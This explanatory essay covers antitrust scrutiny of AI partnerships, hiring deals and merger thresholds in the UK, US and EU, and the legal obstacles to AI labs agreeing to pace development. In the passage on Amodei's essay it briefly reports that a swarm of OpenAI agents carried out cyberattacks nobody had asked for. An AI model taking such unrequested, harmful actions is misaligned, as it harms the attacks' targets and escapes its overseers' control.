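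OpenAI had made a deal with Apple, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, much of it from new investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on OpenAI's models.

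On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, and it said this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The decision is defensible on the evidence, since OpenAI could find other investors and suppliers and so was making some decisions for itself. But the investigation lasted 15 months, and the CMA relied partly on a change that Microsoft had announced only six weeks before the decision. Scrutiny may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, though OpenAI's growing need for compute gave both companies a reason to do so anyway.

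The CMA also examined three other partnerships in 2024 and could not review any of them.

| Partnership | CMA decision | Why it did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral AI | May 2024 | No material influence; Microsoft had invested only €15 million in the French developer |
| Amazon/Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share were both too small; the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence |
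| Alphabet/Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |

The Amazon result would be harder to repeat. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal in which one party has at least 33 per cent of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other, however small, has some link to the UK. Amazon's share of UK cloud spending would put it near or above the 33 per cent threshold, but the CMA would still have to prove material influence.

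### Hiring deals

In a hiring deal, a large firm takes on a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology. The CMA has treated one such deal as a merger, although hiring deals look less like mergers than a $13 billion investment does. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology. Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI. In September the CMA held that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise, because the team, its know-how and the licence were together enough of a business to count as one. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

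The OpenAI partnership was far more important commercially, but merger law depends on whether a business has changed hands or come under a new level of control. Almost all of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft, while OpenAI still had its own management and staff. The Inflection decision means that a company cannot avoid UK merger control just by hiring people instead of buying shares. However, a hiring deal can pass easily if the start-up was already struggling, as many that accept these deals are.

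American authorities have had more trouble. The FTC staff described two similar deals from 2024, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.ai, for which Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. The FTC was investigating the Adept deal by the time of the joint statement, according to HFW's *Regulators joint statement on competition in artificial intelligence*. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed a non-exclusive licence for the chip start-up Groq's technology and recruited its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the DOJ soon opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid antitrust review, and has sent a formal request for information.

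Nvidia can point out that Groq still exists, is free to license its technology to others, and never had the right to keep its engineers. All of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it once did. Stanciuc thinks the case would be difficult because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. The Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, does not require control, however, and it covers the purchase of part of a company's shares or assets. But the rules on advance notice generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase and a non-exclusive one as an ordinary contract. The DOJ would need to show that the licence and the hiring together amounted to an acquisition. It could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

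### Small revenues and the EU thresholds

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains "decisive influence" over another, a test closer to the UK's de facto control than to material influence. According to HFW, the Commission dropped its merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI on that basis in June 2024, although Vestager still had questions about whether exclusivity clauses in their agreement hurt competitors. The Commission can pursue such questions under the ordinary rules on anticompetitive agreements, which do not depend on control.

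The second obstacle is turnover, because a start-up can be worth billions before its sales come near the EU thresholds. Under the main EU test, the companies must have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test has lower figures, but still requires at least two companies to have more than €100 million each in the EU.

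From 2021 the Commission tried to get round this by encouraging national authorities to refer deals under Article 22 of the EU merger regulation, even when those authorities could not review the deals themselves. It used this approach to block gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no European sales. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the approach was unlawful. The Commission then withdrew its guidance and its Illumina decisions, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes. Seven national authorities also withdrew their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The CMA found that UK law did cover the Inflection deal and cleared it the day after the judgment.

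The judgment left open what happens when a country gives its authority a power to "call in" deals below the usual thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the Israeli software start-up Run:ai, whose revenues were "negligible", according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Italy referred the purchase to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October and approved the deal without conditions on 20 December, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*.

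Nvidia sued even though it had won approval. It argues that Italy's call-in power was loosely defined and discretionary, so companies could not know in advance which deals they had to submit (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). It also argues that Italy made its request too late. At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to expand its powers without new legislation (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

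Nvidia has a point that turnover thresholds give companies more certainty than call-in powers, because a company can tell before it signs whether it must notify a deal. But turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a start-up that costs $700 million and has almost no sales. Call-in powers have also imposed only a light burden so far. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said in June that nine EU countries had them and that nearly all of them except Italy had used them on only one merger. Another 12 countries are due to get such powers, according to *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026).

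If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still call in deals, but they could not refer them to the Commission. The "huge headache" Gray describes is that several countries might then review the same deal at different times, which would also be worse for the companies. A win for the Commission would help it review small takeovers but do little about partnerships, because authorities can still call in only mergers.

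### Looser exclusivity, more investors

The partnerships have become much less exclusive since the FTC staff studied them. On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI's restructured for-profit company and give up its right of first refusal over compute. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would become non-exclusive. These changes removed the exclusive terms that had worried the CMA most, although the $250 billion commitment still ties OpenAI to Microsoft.

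Anthropic was less tied to one partner from the start, because both Amazon and Google had invested. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. This is again circular spending, on a larger scale but with more suppliers. Anthropic can now bargain with three large, competing cloud companies, which makes it harder for any of them to dictate terms.

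The same deal gave Microsoft a financial interest in two leading developers that compete with each other and with its own models. Merger control is poorly suited to this because authorities look for influence or control in each relationship separately. A small stake in Anthropic may give Microsoft neither, even if owning part of both companies makes it less inclined to compete with them for customers.

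## The three principles and the promise to act early

Even when a partnership falls outside merger control, an authority can examine how the firms in it treat rivals and customers. The principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice roughly describe the treatment the authorities want to see. The joint statement explains each principle in no more than four sentences and gives no examples, so critics had to guess how the authorities would apply them.

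### Fair dealing, interoperability and choice

Fair dealing rules out exclusionary tactics. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes an example from Gail Slater, who led the DOJ's antitrust division in 2025. A dominant cloud company might charge less for its own AI products, give them better access to compute or build them more closely into its service. A developer renting from that company could then lose customers even if its model were better.

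Abbott, on the blog Truth on the Market, called fair dealing a subjective standard that could help companies the government favours at the expense of more efficient ones. The principle is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers exclusion by firms with market power, which courts have ruled on for decades. But Abbott has a point about borderline cases. In Slater's example, an authority would have to decide whether the cloud company's low prices reflected lower costs or an attempt to drive out rivals, and calling the prices unfair would not help it decide.

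Interoperability would, for example, let a developer download an open model and run it on either an Nvidia or an AMD chip without rewriting much code. Abbott objected to making this compulsory because it could encourage competitors to collude and would require courts to supervise technical details they may not understand. Another objection was that rivals could use a platform without sharing the cost of building it, so its owner would have less reason to improve it.

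These drawbacks are serious, but they come from mandates, and the statement contains none. The authorities wrote only that competition "will likely be greater" when AI products and inputs interoperate. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained that the principle is vague, which is a harder objection to answer. Two AI products might interoperate by running on the same chips, by exchanging data or by letting users move their chat history. Each would burden a company differently, and the authorities don't say which they mean.

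Choice means that businesses and consumers can pick from different products and switch later. A company that has built its customer service on one developer's model may have to break a long contract and test everything again to switch, which is the kind of lock-in the authorities want to examine. Abbott thought that choice was meaningless in isolation and that officials were badly placed to decide how many options a market should have. This objection doesn't apply, because the authorities refer to choices "resulting from a competitive process" and don't propose a number.

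Castro also suspected that the principles were "designed to create new rules and expectations". The authorities wrote that competition questions in AI would be "fact-specific" and that the principles would "generally" help, and the FTC repeated both qualifications in its announcement. To win a case, an authority therefore has to prove on the facts that a company broke a law, not just that it ignored a principle. The qualifications also mean that a company cannot learn from the principles whether a particular contract is safe.

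Abbott feared that the statement would discourage investment and deals between large platforms and small developers. Nobody can measure the deals that companies decided against, but a large effect seems unlikely given later deals, including the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025.

### The case for acting early, and its price

The authorities promised to act before risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms", and based their argument on the history of online platforms. A senior DOJ official in a later US administration made the same argument in March 2026, saying that US enforcers had moved too slowly in the last major phase of the internet, according to May (2026), in *Competitive restraints can stifle innovation, US DOJ official says*. Bologa cites another reason to act early from the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who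 argue that market power in AI does a "double harm" by lowering the wages of workers whom AI displaces and raising the price of AI.

Others worry that authorities will act on a bad forecast. Castro warned against intervening on "worst-case hypotheticals", and Barnett found that technically capable newcomers could generally obtain funding, chips, cloud services and data. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, Ferguson and Holyoak wrote in their January 2025 dissent that regulating too soon "could strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries.

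The disagreement between the two sides can depend on how much damage an authority could repair later. Suppose, for illustration, that a practice has a one in five chance of closing a market, which would do 100 units of harm. A rule against the practice would prevent that harm, but would itself do 15 units of harm if the practice was harmless. The expected harm is 12 units from acting now (four-fifths of 15) and 20 from waiting (one-fifth of 100), so the authority should act. If it could repair half of the damage later, the expected harm from waiting would fall to 10, and it should wait.

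The case for early action depends heavily on whether the harm is irreversible. It is strongest where the authority could easily lift its remedy and rivals would otherwise disappear before a court could rule. The European Commission's WhatsApp order fits fairly well, since it is temporary and restores terms that Meta used to offer. The case is weaker for permanent rules about products that may look quite different in a year.

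### Washington after Khan and Kanter

Khan, Kanter and Vestager have all left the posts they held when they signed. Ferguson succeeded Khan at the FTC and was still chair in September 2026. Slater took over Kanter's division but had left by April 2026, when Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi as its acting head. Assefi wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the law on sharing information and collaborating.

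President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review also covered the agency's final orders. In December the FTC used that phrase when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The original complaint alleged that people could post these as fake reviews. According to the law firm Proskauer, the FTC now found that the alleged facts did not show a violation, because a potential for misuse was not enough.

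Rytr was a consumer protection case, so cancelling the order did not undo any competition policy. But the FTC's reasoning is in tension with a promise to act before harm occurs. Proskauer concludes that the agency is now less willing to bring cases based on speculative harms, though it still pursues those with concrete evidence of injury. Waiting for such evidence will reduce mistakes, but the agency will tend to act after the harm has occurred.

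The FTC also removed some posts about AI from Khan's time as chair, as Wired reported in October 2025, but left the joint statement online. Critics saw the wider change in attitude as a retreat. In Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025), former FTC official Douglas Farrar accused Trump of telling the agency to "serve as a concierge" for AI companies. In March 2026, Baasch of the White House urged enforcers to be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

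Yet the agencies are still scrutinising AI. The FTC says it is "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026). Bologa adds that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting its control of the processor designs it licenses while competing in data-centre chips. That investigation and the DOJ's inquiries into Nvidia are close to the first risk in the statement. While in office, Slater also rejected the idea that AI companies deserve gentler treatment as national champions, calling it "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption", PYMNTS reported.

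The Trump administration has also applied the principle of choice to political viewpoints, which the DOJ argues antitrust law can protect. In September 2025 Slater said that a range of AI systems would give consumers choices and protect "the free flow of information in our democracy". The 2024 statement had used almost the same words, but about writers and publishers facing too few buyers. Abbott's warning that officials could bend broad principles towards their own preferences is more convincing given this new use, though Abbott was warning about fair dealing.

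### London and Brussels

In Britain the pressure came from a government anxious about economic growth. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, initially as interim chair. In May it issued a formal statement of priorities, called a "strategic steer", which asked the CMA to support growth and investment. The CMA still decided individual cases independently, and it promised quicker and more predictable decisions.

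It is hard to say how much this changed the CMA's work on AI. The CMA accepted voluntary changes from Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, as one would expect from an authority under such pressure. But seven months later it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which could lead to binding rules. The CMA did not review the big AI partnerships, but that is poor evidence either way because it had concluded that they did not meet the legal test for a merger.

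The European Commission has stayed closest to the promise to act early. Ribera argued in September 2026 that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). The WhatsApp order had already put this into practice against an American company. The Commission has an advantage because it can impose interim measures itself, whereas the US agencies generally have to ask a court.

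Abbott had urged the FTC and the DOJ to disavow the statement publicly. Neither agency appears to have done so, nor do the four authorities appear to have jointly renewed it. The UK government's website still carries the full text. The US Department of Justice's press release announcing the statement, *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission*, is now archived under a notice that its information "may be outdated". The notice concerns the page's age, not policy. The statement was never binding, so officials can ignore it without withdrawing it.

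### A request to slow down together

The signatories had not discussed whether AI companies could legally agree to limit the pace of development for safety, a problem that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which Amodei acknowledged would be "legally challenging" without government support.

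The legal difficulty is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might put a joint pause in the per se category.

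Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the scheme raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. If each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the risk falls in between, since one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an agreement.

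Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI might be different, because a disaster could harm millions of people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

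Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed on a slowdown when their leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking for an exemption. Publicly approving a proposal is not the same as making a binding agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence than the leaders' social media posts.

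Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Others opposed any exemption, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson, speaking personally, found it "deeply suspicious" that companies wanted both new regulations and an exemption, because the regulations could keep newcomers out.

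Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's reply. A moat is whatever protects an established firm from competitors, and the 2024 signatories had also warned of firms that "deepen their moats". Law360 describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration's objection is strong if the leading companies help write costly rules that every newcomer must follow. It is weaker against a pause that binds only the leaders, since that would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

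Some of the administration's usual opponents agreed with it. Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, noting that Anthropic, which had proposed slowing the race, was winning it.

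Officials in Brussels took different positions. Ribera's appears in the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But on 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). A month later Henna Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, said that relentless competition was pushing companies to relax their efforts (Cyprus News Agency, *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ*, 2026).

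Both views can be right about different dangers. If a chatbot leaks a customer's data, the customer can move to a safer rival, so competition gives developers a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker when most of the victims would not be customers. Amanda Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, describe the race on safety as a collective action problem: all the developers might be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. More competitors would not solve this and could make it worse, because more developers would have to agree to cooperate.

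The joint statement offers little help with this problem. The signatories warned that algorithms could help competitors "collude on other terms or business strategies", but did not discuss cooperation on safety. They came closest when they promised to scrutinise claims that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security. That promise suggests some distrust of powerful firms that cite safety as a reason to limit competition, but it is no guide to how an authority should treat a genuine safety agreement.

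Many antitrust experts would leave the law alone and have the agencies explain it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert answers that the business lobby published in November, found little support for an exemption and considerable support for guidance. Companies could ask the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The DOJ and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would make companies less nervous about the agencies, but it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

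By the end of November, Amodei was placing more emphasis on approaches that require no agreement between competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A company can act alone or obey a statute without colluding with its rivals. But Congress has not passed such a statute, and Felstead doubts that a pause by one developer would achieve much while the others continue.
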